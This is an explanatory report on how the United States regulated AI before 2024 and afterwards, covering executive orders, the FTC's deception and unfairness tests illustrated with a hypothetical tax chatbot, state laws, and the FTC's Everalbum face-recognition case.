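# US regulation of AI before 2024: the Federal Trade Commission, and California's rules on driverless cars and government algorithms

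## How the United States governed AI without an AI law

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, today mostly by learning patterns from data. Through the end of 2023, the United States had no general law regulating it. Companies that built or used AI were subject to older laws on consumer fraud, lending, discrimination and road safety, which agencies and courts applied case by case. They also had to follow a growing number of state and city laws on particular uses of AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, did much of the federal enforcement. California wrote some of the most detailed state rules on driverless cars and also legislated on government use of algorithms.

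Congress enacted the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 on January 1, 2021, as part of a defense bill. The act now forms most of the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. It organizes federal research and standards work but puts no duties on companies that sell AI products.

### Who could make the rules

A statute is a law passed by a legislature, such as the 2020 initiative act. Only Congress can pass federal statutes, and it usually leaves the details to an agency. A regulation is a binding rule that an agency issues under power granted by a statute, usually after publishing a draft and taking comments. Regulation B, for example, requires lenders to explain why they refuse credit, and it applies equally to banks that use machine-learning models and banks that rely on loan officers.

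Guidance is weaker because it is an agency's published view of what the law requires and does not itself bind anyone. In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, told lenders that they had to give specific reasons for refusing credit, even when they used a complicated algorithm. The guidance added no new duty, and a lender could still argue in court that the bureau had misread the law, though few would want to be the test case.

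Agencies also bring cases against individual companies. Many of these end in a consent order, a settlement that binds the company to terms without a ruling on whether it broke the law. In 2021 the photo-storage company Everalbum accepted one that required it to delete face-recognition models. A consent order applies only to the company that accepts it, but other companies' lawyers read it to see what the agency objects to.

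The president can instruct the executive branch by executive order, but he cannot use an order to create duties for private companies unless a statute already gives him that power. A less obvious limit, important for AI, was that presidents of both parties had generally encouraged the "independent regulatory agencies", which include the FTC and the CFPB, rather than commanding them.

States do not need Congress's permission to legislate, because the Tenth Amendment to the Constitution leaves them the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. Cities can legislate as far as their state lets them. However, federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. Congress can write preemption expressly into a statute, and courts can also find it implied, for instance where a company could not obey both laws at once. Driverless cars are the usual AI example.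 Under the federal vehicle safety statute, no state may keep a different standard for an aspect of a vehicle's performance that a federal standard already covers. California can therefore decide who may run a driverless car on its roads, but it cannot write its own rule for the brakes. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have widened this bar to the design of automated cars generally, but the Senate never passed it. Preemption requires a federal law that displaces the state one, and there was hardly any federal law on AI in general.

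### What the executive branch issued, 2019 to 2023

Between February 2019 and October 2023, the executive branch issued six documents that people still cite as American AI policy, but only the last one required private companies to do anything.

President Trump signed the first order on AI, Executive Order 13859, on February 11, 2019. *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was mostly about research. It told agencies to prioritize AI in their budgets and give researchers more access to federal data and computing power. It defined "artificial intelligence" as the full extent of federal investments in AI, a definition that would be strange in a regulation. On regulation, Trump gave the president's budget office 180 days to write a memo to agencies, and told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to plan for technical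 standards. The order ends with the standard clause that it creates no right a person could enforce in court.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020) took nearly 21 months, according to FedScoop, a news site on government technology. In it, Director Russell Vought set out ten principles, including public participation, fairness and disclosure, but made restraint the default. He told agencies to avoid any approach that held AI to "an impossibly high standard", and to consider new regulation only after deciding that federal regulation was necessary. They were to compare an AI system's risks with those of whatever it would replace. If the system lowered the overall risk, the rules should presumably permit it. Vought also suggested that agencies might use their powers against "inconsistent, burdensome, and duplicative State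 laws", an idea that returned in 2025.

What the memo could compel was paperwork. Each agency with regulatory powers had to list its statutory authority over AI and any rules it was planning, by May 17, 2021, a date that fell four months into the next administration. The Department of Energy's *M-21-06* (2021), its public reply, is a single sentence long in substance: the department "has no information" to give. (The memo left out the government's own use of AI, which Trump covered in a separate order of December 2020.)

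The Biden administration shifted the emphasis from regulatory restraint to rights, but at first its approach had no more legal force. In October 2022, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published a white paper, the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which set out five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative to automated systems. According to its legal disclaimer, the Blueprint is non-binding, "does not constitute U.S. government policy", and does not change how any existing statute is interpreted. In *AI Bill of Rights Provides Actionable Instructions for Companies, Agencies, and Legislators* (2022), Ben Winters, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, still found it useful as a list of measures for people with the power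 to enact them.

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, as Congress had asked in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The framework gives organizations a method for managing AI risks, under four headings. "Govern" means deciding who is responsible, "map" means working out where a system will operate and whom it could hurt, "measure" means testing for those harms, and "manage" means acting on the results. Using the framework is voluntary, but it can gain legal effect when a customer writes it into a contract or a legislature refers to it. Colorado's legislature did so in 2024, when it made compliance with the framework part of a legal defense.

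In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the promises set out in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. They agreed to test the security of their systems before release, share information about risks and invest in cybersecurity, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). Some commitments also provided for outside oversight, the Associated Press noted in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023). If a company broke its promises, the government had no contract to sue on. The closest thing to a sanction was Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids deceptive business practices and so can apply to a company that publicly promises one thing and does another.

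Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, was a different kind of document. It runs to 36 pages of the Federal Register and most of it, like the earlier orders, instructs agencies. One section reached companies. In the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute about industry and national defense, and told the Commerce Department to demand regular reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could, for example, help a non-expert make a biological weapon or carry out powerful cyberattacks. Developers had to report:

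- their training plans, and how they protected the training run from intruders;
- who held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine what the model does), and how securely;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.

Until Commerce could write better criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. At full capacity, a cluster at that threshold would take 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to train a model at the 10²⁶ threshold. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, at roughly a fifth of 10²⁶, so the duty was aimed at the next generation of models.

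Even here, developers only had to report. A developer with alarming test results had to give them to the government, but it needed no license and could still release the model. The order's definition of "agency" also excluded the independent regulators. Biden could order the Labor Department to publish guidance on hiring algorithms for federal contractors, but he only "encouraged" the FTC and the CFPB to consider using their powers.

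### The bill that would have required impact assessments

The Algorithmic Accountability Act was the main attempt to put a general duty into statute. Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke, all Democrats, introduced the bill in 2019 and revised versions in February 2022 and September 2023.

The later versions covered automated systems that help make "critical decisions" about people, in areas such as schooling, jobs, credit, health care and housing. The FTC would have had to write regulations making large companies assess these systems before and after putting them to use. Companies would have had to test how well each system worked and whether it worked worse for some groups than for others, keep records of the data behind it, consult people it affected, and try to reduce any serious harm they found. They would have sent the FTC a summary every year, and the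 FTC would have put part of it in a public register. The bill also provided for new technical staff at the commission.

Under existing law, an agency generally learns of a harmful algorithm after it has harmed someone, and then has to reconstruct what happened. The bill's main effect would have been to make the company check for harm beforehand and keep the evidence. It would not have banned any system. None of its three versions reached a committee vote.

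### An old statute and a new model: refusing credit

In some fields, older statutes already covered some uses of AI. The Food and Drug Administration reviewed software that counted as a medical device, and employers who screened applicants by algorithm were still subject to civil rights law. Credit is the clearest case because the lender's duty is so specific. Since 1976 the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled rejected applicants to a statement of reasons. Under Regulation B, a lender must answer within 30 days of receiving a completed application, and if it refuses credit, it must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender can't simply cite internal policy or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

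So how does a lender find the reasons inside a score? The official commentary on Regulation B offers a method: compare the applicant, factor by factor, with people who only just passed. Suppose a lender's model awards points for four things and refuses anyone below 225. (The numbers are invented.)

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 20 | 55 | 35 |
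| Share of credit limit in use | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Record of payments | 45 | 50 | 5 |
| Income | 70 | 65 | none |
| Total | 165 | 230 | |

The applicant scores 165 and is refused credit. The actual reasons are a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit. "Insufficient income" would be a false reason, even if it looked plausible.

A machine-learning model rarely has a points table. Its output may depend on hundreds of inputs in combination, so the lender has to estimate how much each one contributed, and different methods can produce different rankings. In May 2022 the CFPB issued guidance that a lender may not use a model for a decision if it cannot identify specific and accurate reasons for that decision. In September 2023 the bureau added that lenders could not just tick the closest box on the government's sample form. If a model marked someone down because of their profession,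 a letter citing insufficient projected income would probably break the law.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, which limits their use of opaque models even without an AI statute. But the lender must only name the factor, not explain why it counts against people, and the applicant never sees the model. A statement of reasons also does not show whether the model refuses one racial group more often than another. A separate part of the act forbids discrimination, but somebody has to gather the evidence of it.

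### States and cities

State and city lawmakers meanwhile regulated particular uses of AI. Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints or face scans. The law lets individuals sue, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle a suit brought under it over photo tagging. Since 2020, Illinois employers have also had to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyze their video interviews. Colorado in 2021 barred insurers from using outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate. New York City began enforcing a law in July 2023 that bars employers from using automated hiring tools without a recent independent audit for bias.

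### The argument over this arrangement

Defenders of the arrangement thought that AI was too varied for one law. Vought's memo contains most of their case: many AI applications raise no new issues, agencies know their own sectors, and rigid technical requirements would be out of date before they took effect. IBM's Christina Montgomery made a similar argument to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, when she asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI according to their risk rather than the underlying technology. Regulators also stressed existing law because it was the only law they had. That spring, FTC chair Lina Khan joined other enforcement officials in announcing that existing laws had no AI exemption. Biden likewise wrote in Order 14110 that new technology "does not excuse organizations from their legal obligations".

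Critics mostly accepted that existing laws applied to AI but argued that they were not enough. Wyden and his co-sponsors argued that people could not contest a decision when they did not know an algorithm had made it. At the hearing where Montgomery spoke, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for a new agency to license the most capable models, arguing that their dangers fell outside every existing regulator's sector. Businesses, by contrast, complained that state laws were multiplying and were inconsistent with one another.

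The credit example only partly supports the defenders, because it relied on a precise duty that Congress had written decades earlier and that happened to fit. A shopper misidentified by a store's camera has no equivalent right under federal law to a statement of reasons, and has to rely on an agency being able to extend a general ban on unfair practices to cover the case. The Energy Department's one-sentence reply also casts doubt on the claim that agencies would use their own expertise to fill the gaps.

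### After 2023

The federal part of the structure did not last long. Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, in Order 14179, he directed agencies to review what they had done under it (White House, 2025). The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule for large models in September 2024 but had not finalized it. The only duty that the six documents placed on AI companies had lasted less than fifteen months.

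With little federal law left on the subject, the fight moved to the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then tried by order. Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), rests on the complaint that fifty different regimes burden companies, start-ups especially. Since a president cannot repeal a state law, he set his officials to work on it indirectly:

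- The attorney general was to form a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
- Commerce was to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and the states on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state ones.
- The FTC chairman was to issue a policy statement on when the FTC Act preempts state laws that make models alter truthful outputs.
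- Two White House advisers were to draft a preemption statute for Congress, sparing state laws on child safety, data centers and the states' own use of AI.

On the FTC, the contrast with 2023 is hard to miss. Biden had encouraged the independent agencies; Trump wrote that the chairman "shall" act.

The results by late 2026 were modest. The one state law that Trump criticized by name was Colorado's 2024 act against algorithmic discrimination. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a suit against it by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). On May 14 Colorado's governor signed a milder replacement built around notices to consumers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This was arguably a success for federal pressure, but no court decided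 the legal question. In July the FTC sought public comment on its preemption theory in a proposed policy statement, and EPIC replied that the commission has no such power. In a separate private case, a federal court refused in September to block Minnesota's ban on software that makes fake nude images of people, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. That ruling rested mainly on xAI's delay in suing, and xAI has appealed.

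Other states kept legislating. The law firm Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) was already tracking more than 160 state AI laws at the start of the year, and 24 state attorneys general from both parties had objected to preemption by the Federal Communications Commission. By June, states were "increasingly" doing what the president had warned them against, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

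Congress could settle the matter but had not done so by late November 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In June the two had published a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By November 19 Trahan was calling for "floor preemption", which would override only state laws less protective than the federal one. Her party takes control of the House in January 2027, but any bill it passes must still get past a president who prefers light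 regulation. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees this as a reason to expect, or at least hope for, a compromise.

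## The FTC's legal tests and its advice to companies using AI

Most federal enforcement against AI companies relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Congress added this ban in 1938 without defining its terms, and the FTC worked out their meaning over decades of cases about products such as encyclopedias, mouthwash and diet aids. Deception and unfairness have separate tests, and the FTC needs to prove only one to win. It has no authority over some businesses, including banks and airlines.

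To illustrate the tests, suppose a start-up prepares tax returns for freelancers at $60 each. Its website shows a photograph of a smiling woman above the words "Dana, certified accountant", but Dana is a chatbot. It often tells customers to deduct expenses they have no right to deduct, and the company knew about this fault before launch.

### Deception

The FTC (1983) set out three elements of deception in a letter to Congress that lawyers still treat as the standard account. A statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead, it must have that likely effect on consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances, and it must be "material", meaning likely to affect what they choose or do.

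Dana meets the first element in several ways. The start-up falsely states on its website that a certified accountant does the work. It also makes two implied claims. Offering a product for sale implies that it is fit for its purpose, and making an objective claim implies that the seller has some basis for it. The start-up's knowledge of the fault undermines both. The FTC need not produce a customer who believed in Dana, because the test is whether the claim was likely to mislead.

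Under the second element, a company is not liable for foolish readings of its claims. The commission's old example is the shopper who thinks that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. Believing a photograph and a job title is far more reasonable. The FTC need only show that a claim is likely to mislead a significant minority of reasonable customers. If the start-up aimed its advertising at, say, recent immigrants filing for the first time, the FTC would ask how a reasonable member of that group understood it.

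A line in the terms of service saying that Dana "may be automated" would almost certainly not protect the company, because the commissioners assumed in 1983 that reasonable people often skip the fine print. Even telling the customer plainly in the chat, just before payment, might be too late. The FTC had pursued encyclopedia sellers whose representatives lied about why they were at the door, even though the customer learned the truth before buying anything.

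Materiality is easy to show here because the FTC presumes that an express claim matters to buyers. The FTC also does not have to prove a separate financial loss, since it is enough of an injury that customers would have chosen differently. A boast such as "the friendliest tax help in America" would be safe because nobody takes such exaggeration seriously, but the commission once rejected that defense for a television antenna advertised as an "electronic miracle".

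The start-up also could not blame the software. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, objected at a Reuters event in September 2026 to language that treats AI agents as people. He saw such language as an attempt to shield companies from liability for what their tools do.

### Unfairness

The FTC's modern unfairness test resulted from a political defeat. In 1978 the agency proposed limits on television advertising of sugary foods to children. The Washington Post's editorial board mocked the plan as the work of a "great national nanny", and Congress cut back the agency's powers, as Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) recounts. In December 1980 the commissioners sent two senators a narrower definition of unfairness, and in 1994 Congress put its core into the statute.

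That test is now in subsection 45(n) of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2018). The FTC may call a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The commission may treat established public policy as evidence, but not as the main basis of its decision.

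Suppose one of Dana's customers, who pays tax at 22 percent, wrongly deducts $10,000 and so underpays by $2,200. When the tax authorities notice, her injury is the usual 20 percent penalty, $440, plus interest and the trouble of correcting the error. The $2,200 itself is not an injury, because she always owed it. If 5,000 customers are in her position, the penalties alone come to $2.2 million. The FTC has long counted a small harm to many people as substantial.

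It is more debatable whether she could reasonably have avoided the injury. The company's lawyers would say that the rules on deductions are public. But people hire accountants because they don't know those rules, and nothing warned her of the fault. A prominent warning would help the company more on this question than the buried disclaimer helps it on deception.

The size of the benefits depends heavily on how one describes the practice. "Selling cheap automated tax help" has large benefits, since many customers would otherwise have paid an accountant several hundred dollars or struggled alone. If the practice is instead "selling tax software with a known fault", the only benefit is whatever the company saved by not fixing the fault. The FTC would choose the second description, and much of the case would depend on whether a judge accepted it.

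A practice can be unfair even if it deceives no one. If Dana introduced itself as software on the first screen, it would no longer mislead customers about its identity, but they would still pay the penalties. This makes the unfairness test useful against AI systems whose makers promised nothing to the people harmed, but also easier to apply too broadly.

### When a company must admit to using a bot

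Without the photograph and the job title, the start-up's chat window would probably not be deceptive, even if it was marked "Support" and answered questions about file formats without revealing that it is a program. "Not all omissions are deceptive, even if providing the information would benefit consumers," the FTC wrote in 1983. An omission breaks the law when it makes something else misleading, such as a claim or a reasonable expectation.

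So the FTC would have to show that customers take an unmarked chat window for a person, and that they would behave differently if they knew it was a machine. An old case about souvenirs suggests how that could fail. Leonard Porter sold unmarked craft goods in Alaska, and the agency's lawyers argued that buyers would assume Alaska Natives had made them by hand. The commission dismissed the complaint because the lawyers had no evidence that buyers assumed this. With chatbots, the evidence presumably gets weaker every year as people come to expect a machine.

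Section 5 therefore contains no general duty to disclose the use of AI. A company must disclose it when its statements, or the setting it has created, would otherwise mislead people. The FTC (2016) took the same approach to advertisements that look like something else, such as a news article, reasoning that the format can mislead people even if every claim about the product is true.

California's 2018 bot disclosure act, SB 1001, expressly prohibits some deceptive uses of bots. It took effect in July 2019. The act defines a bot as an online account whose posts or actions are all, or nearly all, automated. It applies to anyone who uses a bot to communicate online with a person in California, intending to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity. The user must also be trying to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication, to encourage a sale or influence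 a vote. Anyone who discloses the bot clearly and conspicuously is not liable.

The act is a ban with an exception for disclosure. It would cover Dana, if the state could prove intent, but not the support window. For sales, it is narrower than Section 5, because the FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. California added coverage of elections, which are not commerce, and a clear statement of how a company can avoid liability. A later state law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, does not require proof of intent. Operators must give notice whenever a reasonable person would take the bot for a human.

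### The advice of 2020 to 2023

The FTC's first broad advice on AI was a blog post, Andrew Smith's *Using Artificial Intelligence and Algorithms* (2020). Smith, who ran the agency's Bureau of Consumer Protection at the time, stressed that automated decisions were not new and that the FTC had been bringing cases about them for years. He told companies to be transparent, explain their decisions, make sure those decisions are fair, use sound data and models, and hold themselves accountable.

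On transparency, Smith warned that a company whose chatbot misled people could face the same kind of action as Ashley Madison, a dating site for adulterers that had lured customers with fake profiles, and Devumi, which had sold fake followers on social media. Those cases involved little or no AI. He also cited CompuCredit, a credit card marketer that used an undisclosed scoring model to cut some customers' credit limits when they used their cards in places such as bars and massage parlors.

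On data, Smith's example was RealPage, which paid a $3 million penalty because it had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that its software accurately matched housing applicants to criminal records. That case came under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which since 1970 has governed companies that compile reports on people for lenders, employers and landlords. On accountability, he suggested outside testing, and cited a health-care algorithm that independent researchers found had favored healthier white patients over sicker Black ones.

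Smith mixed legal duties with good practice, sometimes in the same paragraph. Under one heading, he told companies to explain the decision whenever an algorithm denied someone "something of value", but the law he cited was about credit. The table separates the legal duties from the good practice.

| Advice | Where federal law required it | Where it was only advice |
|---|---|---|
| Don't mislead people about a chatbot | Commerce generally, under Section 5 | Labeling a bot that misleads nobody |
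| Explain a refusal | Credit; a notice was also due when a decision relied on a consumer report | Most other refusals |
| Keep data accurate | Companies that compile consumer reports, and those that supply them with data | Most other companies |
| Test for biased results | Nowhere in general, although civil rights laws forbade some of the discrimination a test might find | The testing itself |
| Bring in outside experts | Nowhere in general | Everywhere |

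A summary on Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington, slightly misstated Smith's advice on chatbots as a duty to disclose. It said that it should be clear to consumers that they are dealing with an AI tool, but Smith had only told companies to be careful not to mislead people.

In April 2021 Elisa Jillson, an FTC lawyer, followed with *Aiming for Truth, Fairness, and Equity in Your Company's Use of AI*. She added a warning about exaggeration, which was ordinary advertising law. A developer that promised "100% unbiased hiring decisions" could face a deception case if it had built its algorithm from data that lacked racial or gender diversity. She also wrote that selling or using a racially biased algorithm could itself violate Section 5. This went further, because Congress had dealt with discrimination in separate statutes and Jillson had no court ruling on biased algorithms to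 cite. In September 2023 a federal judge in Texas held that the CFPB's very similar power over unfair practices does not extend to discrimination. The ruling did not bind the FTC, but it weakened the case for applying Section 5 to discrimination.

Michael Atleson, a lawyer in the FTC's advertising division, wrote the best-known posts of 2023. His advice in *Keep Your AI Claims in Check*, published in February, follows from the 1983 test. He asked marketers whether they were exaggerating what a product could do, whether they could prove that it beat a product without AI, and whether it contained any AI at all. He added that using an AI tool to develop a product does not put AI in the product.

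His March 2023 post, on chatbots, deepfakes and voice clones, went further. He told makers of tools that other people might use for fraud to consider that risk before release, build in lasting safeguards and, if necessary, not sell the product. He thought it could be illegal to offer a tool that was effectively designed to deceive, even if deception was not its only purpose. The FTC used a version of this idea in its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, but set the order aside the next year.

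In *The Luring Test*, published in May 2023, Atleson warned that people tend to trust machines that seem neutral or friendly, and that a company could exploit this to manipulate them into bad decisions about money, health or housing. He wrote that chatbots should keep paid placements distinct from their other answers, and that people should know whether they are talking to a person or a machine. The law on disguised advertising firmly supports separating paid placements, but Section 5 provides no firm basis for a general rule that people must be told when they are talking to a machine.

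FTC staff wrote these posts, and even the head of a bureau cannot bind the commission. The commissioners voted for the FTC's 2023 policy statement on biometric data, which gave it more weight but did not make it a rule.

### What a first offender risks

A company that breaks Section 5 for the first time usually pays no fine. In the standard procedure, the FTC issues a complaint, holds a hearing and, if it wins, orders the company to stop. The company can appeal to a federal court. It owes a civil penalty only if it later violates the order. The statute sets the maximum penalty at $10,000 per violation, which inflation adjustments had raised to just over $50,000 by 2023. Each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation.

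There are two main exceptions. The FTC can seek penalties at once from a company that knowingly breaks one of its rules. It can also seek them from a company that knowingly does something the commission has already found unfair or deceptive in a final order, even if the order was against someone else. Since 1994, the statute has excluded consent orders from the second exception.

The start-up behind Dana could therefore expect an order to stop making false claims about accountants, and probably many years of compliance reports. In some cases the FTC has also required companies to delete their models, and Everalbum was the first face-recognition company to face this demand. Refunds for customers are harder to obtain.

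For decades the FTC got refunds by suing directly in federal court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets a court issue a "permanent injunction". In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, a lower court had used this power to order a payday lending business run by Scott Tucker to pay $1.27 billion. In April 2021, three days after Jillson's post, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that such an injunction can stop future conduct but cannot require repayment for past conduct.

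The FTC still has a slower route to refunds. It first has to win an order in its own proceeding, then sue and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. That should not be hard to show for a fictitious accountant, but it might be for honestly labeled software that gives poor tax advice. The House of Representatives voted in July 2021 to restore the FTC's old power, but the Senate did not. Some companies also agree to pay as part of a settlement. For example, the FTC lists a 2025 final order under which accessiBe, which sells an AI tool for making websites accessible, paid $1 million.

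A rule would let the FTC seek penalties from those who knowingly break it. But rules under Section 5 take longer to make than most federal regulations. The FTC must publish an advance notice and then a proposal, offer an informal hearing at which interested parties can sometimes cross-examine witnesses, and show that the practice is prevalent. Congress created most of this procedure in 1975 and added the advance notice in 1980, after the fight over children's advertising.

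In August 2022 the FTC began this procedure with a notice on "commercial surveillance", its term for the collection and sale of people's data. The commissioners approved the notice three to two. It contained 95 questions, including some on faulty and discriminatory algorithms. The agency had not published a proposed rule by the time Lina Khan, the chair who began the effort, left in early 2025. The FTC did finish some narrower rules. One against impersonating businesses and government agencies took a little over two years and was ready in early 2024, and one against fake reviews, including those written by AI, followed that August. The procedure is slow, but it seems to be a bigger obstacle to ambitious rules than to modest ones.

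### Thirteen cases and no ruling

TechFreedom, a think tank generally skeptical of regulation, argues that the FTC's cases did not settle what the law means for AI. Its *Deceptive AI Policy Statement* (2026), a March letter by its president, Berin Szóka, counted thirteen consumer-protection cases on the FTC's own list of AI matters. As far as Szóka could tell, none had led to a decision on the merits by a court, the commission or one of its administrative judges. The FTC's earlier policy statements on unfairness and deception had summarized decided cases. Szóka argued that there were no decided AI cases to summarize, so the FTC could at most explain how it thought the old principles might apply.

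His count also matters for penalties, because without a contested AI case that ended in a final order, the FTC has none to cite when it seeks money from another company. It has to rely on older orders about matters such as unproven advertising claims. It mailed those orders to some 670 companies in April 2023 as a warning.

The best-known reply on the FTC's behalf comes from privacy law and predates most of the AI cases. In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued that the agency's settlements work much like judges' precedents, because lawyers study them and companies adjust to them. Something like this clearly happens, but courts have been less convinced. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC proceed against the Wyndham hotel group over poor data security. The judges found that the unfairness test itself gave Wyndham fair notice and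 that the FTC's earlier complaints helped, but they thought the consent orders were of little use in telling a company what the law required.

A simpler defense is that most of the AI cases needed no new law. Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, describes the recent ones as cases about deceptive claims, which the FTC has been bringing for most of a century. TechFreedom's objection is therefore weak for advertising cases, but much stronger for theories that stretch the legal meaning of unfairness, such as liability for biased algorithms or for tools that other people misuse. A company that settles one of those cases may be giving in to a reading of the law that no judge would accept.

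### What is left of the guidance

In March 2025 the FTC, by then under Ferguson, removed more than 300 posts from its website, most of them from Khan's time, according to Gizmodo's *Trump’s FTC Deletes Blogs Critical of Amazon and Microsoft*. WIRED, which broke the story, said the FTC had removed four years' worth of business guidance. That would include the posts by Jillson and Atleson, but not Smith's, which dates from Trump's first term. Later that year WIRED found that other AI posts had disappeared, including one from October 2023 on consumers' complaints about AI.

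Both legal tests are still in force, because deleting a post does not change the law. The advice on bias has lost more of its support, because in April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases based on "disparate impact", in which a policy that looks neutral harms one group more than others. Testing for disparate impact was central to Smith's section on fairness.

Ferguson has generally preferred familiar deception cases to new theories, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *No More Rytr’s Block*. His main addition to the guidance, the FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), is less cautious. The July proposal, which also contains the agency's preemption theory, starts from the premise that AI companies promise accurate and objective answers, expressly or by implication. A company that secretly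 steers its system toward some other goal, ideological or commercial, may therefore be deceiving its users. Ordinary mistakes generally do not count as deception, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). A company can protect itself by disclosing its goals, but must do so repeatedly and conspicuously, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026).

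This follows the 1983 test in outline, but there is little evidence for the parts that are hardest to prove. The FTC does not automatically presume that an implied claim is material, and it would have to show what users expect of a chatbot on a disputed question. All but one of its examples are hypothetical, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE* (2026), and the exception is a conventional false-advertising case.

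TechFreedom had anticipated the problem in its March letter, where it quoted Ferguson's own 2024 dissent. Ferguson, then in the minority, had complained about agencies that announce "de facto rules through an ostensibly nonbinding Policy Statement". The comment period, which TechFreedom had urged, closed on July 31, and the statement is still a proposal.

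## Everalbum: a false promise about face recognition and an order to delete models

Everalbum, a San Francisco company, ran a photo-storage app called Ever. About 12 million people had installed it by January 2021, when the FTC brought a case against the company. The FTC's *Complaint* alleged ordinary deception, saying that Everalbum had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos and whether it deleted the photos when they left. Everalbum settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Unusually, the settlement also required it to destroy models it had built from users' photos.

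### How family photos became training data

Everalbum's app, Ever, stored people's photos online, which freed up space on their phones, and sorted them into albums by place and date. In February 2017 Everalbum added a feature called "Friends", which used face recognition to group photos by who was in them. Users could tag a face with a name such as "Jane" or "Mom". Everalbum switched the feature on for everyone who used the mobile app and gave them no way to switch it off.

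Face recognition soon became the company's main hope of making money. Its chief executive, Doug Aley, told NBC News that a free app with a few paid extras "wasn't going to be a venture-scale business" (Solon and Farivar 2019, *Ever, the photo storage app, has a side business*). Everalbum offered businesses face recognition for purposes such as security and payments, under a brand first called Ever AI and later Paravision. After announcing the new focus, the company raised $16 million, more than half of all the investment it had received by 2019.

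The photos were valuable for training face recognition models, which convert a picture of a face into a list of numbers called a "face embedding". Training adjusts a model until two pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce different ones. A developer therefore needs many pictures of each person and a way of knowing that they show the same person. Ever's users had supplied both by uploading and tagging their family photos. On four occasions, Everalbum used scripts to select faces that were sharp, large enough and tagged often enough, and combined them with public datasets. In all, it used millions of users' images.

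| Dataset compiled | Users left out because of where they lived or what they chose | What Everalbum did with the resulting technology |
|---|---|---|
| Fall 2017 | None | Discarded it after testing |
| April 2018 | Those apparently in the US or the European Union | Discarded it after testing |
| June 2018 | Those apparently in Illinois, Texas, Washington or the European Union | Sent it to NIST for accuracy tests |
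| August 2019 | Those who had not turned face recognition on | Used it in Ever and in Paravision's products |

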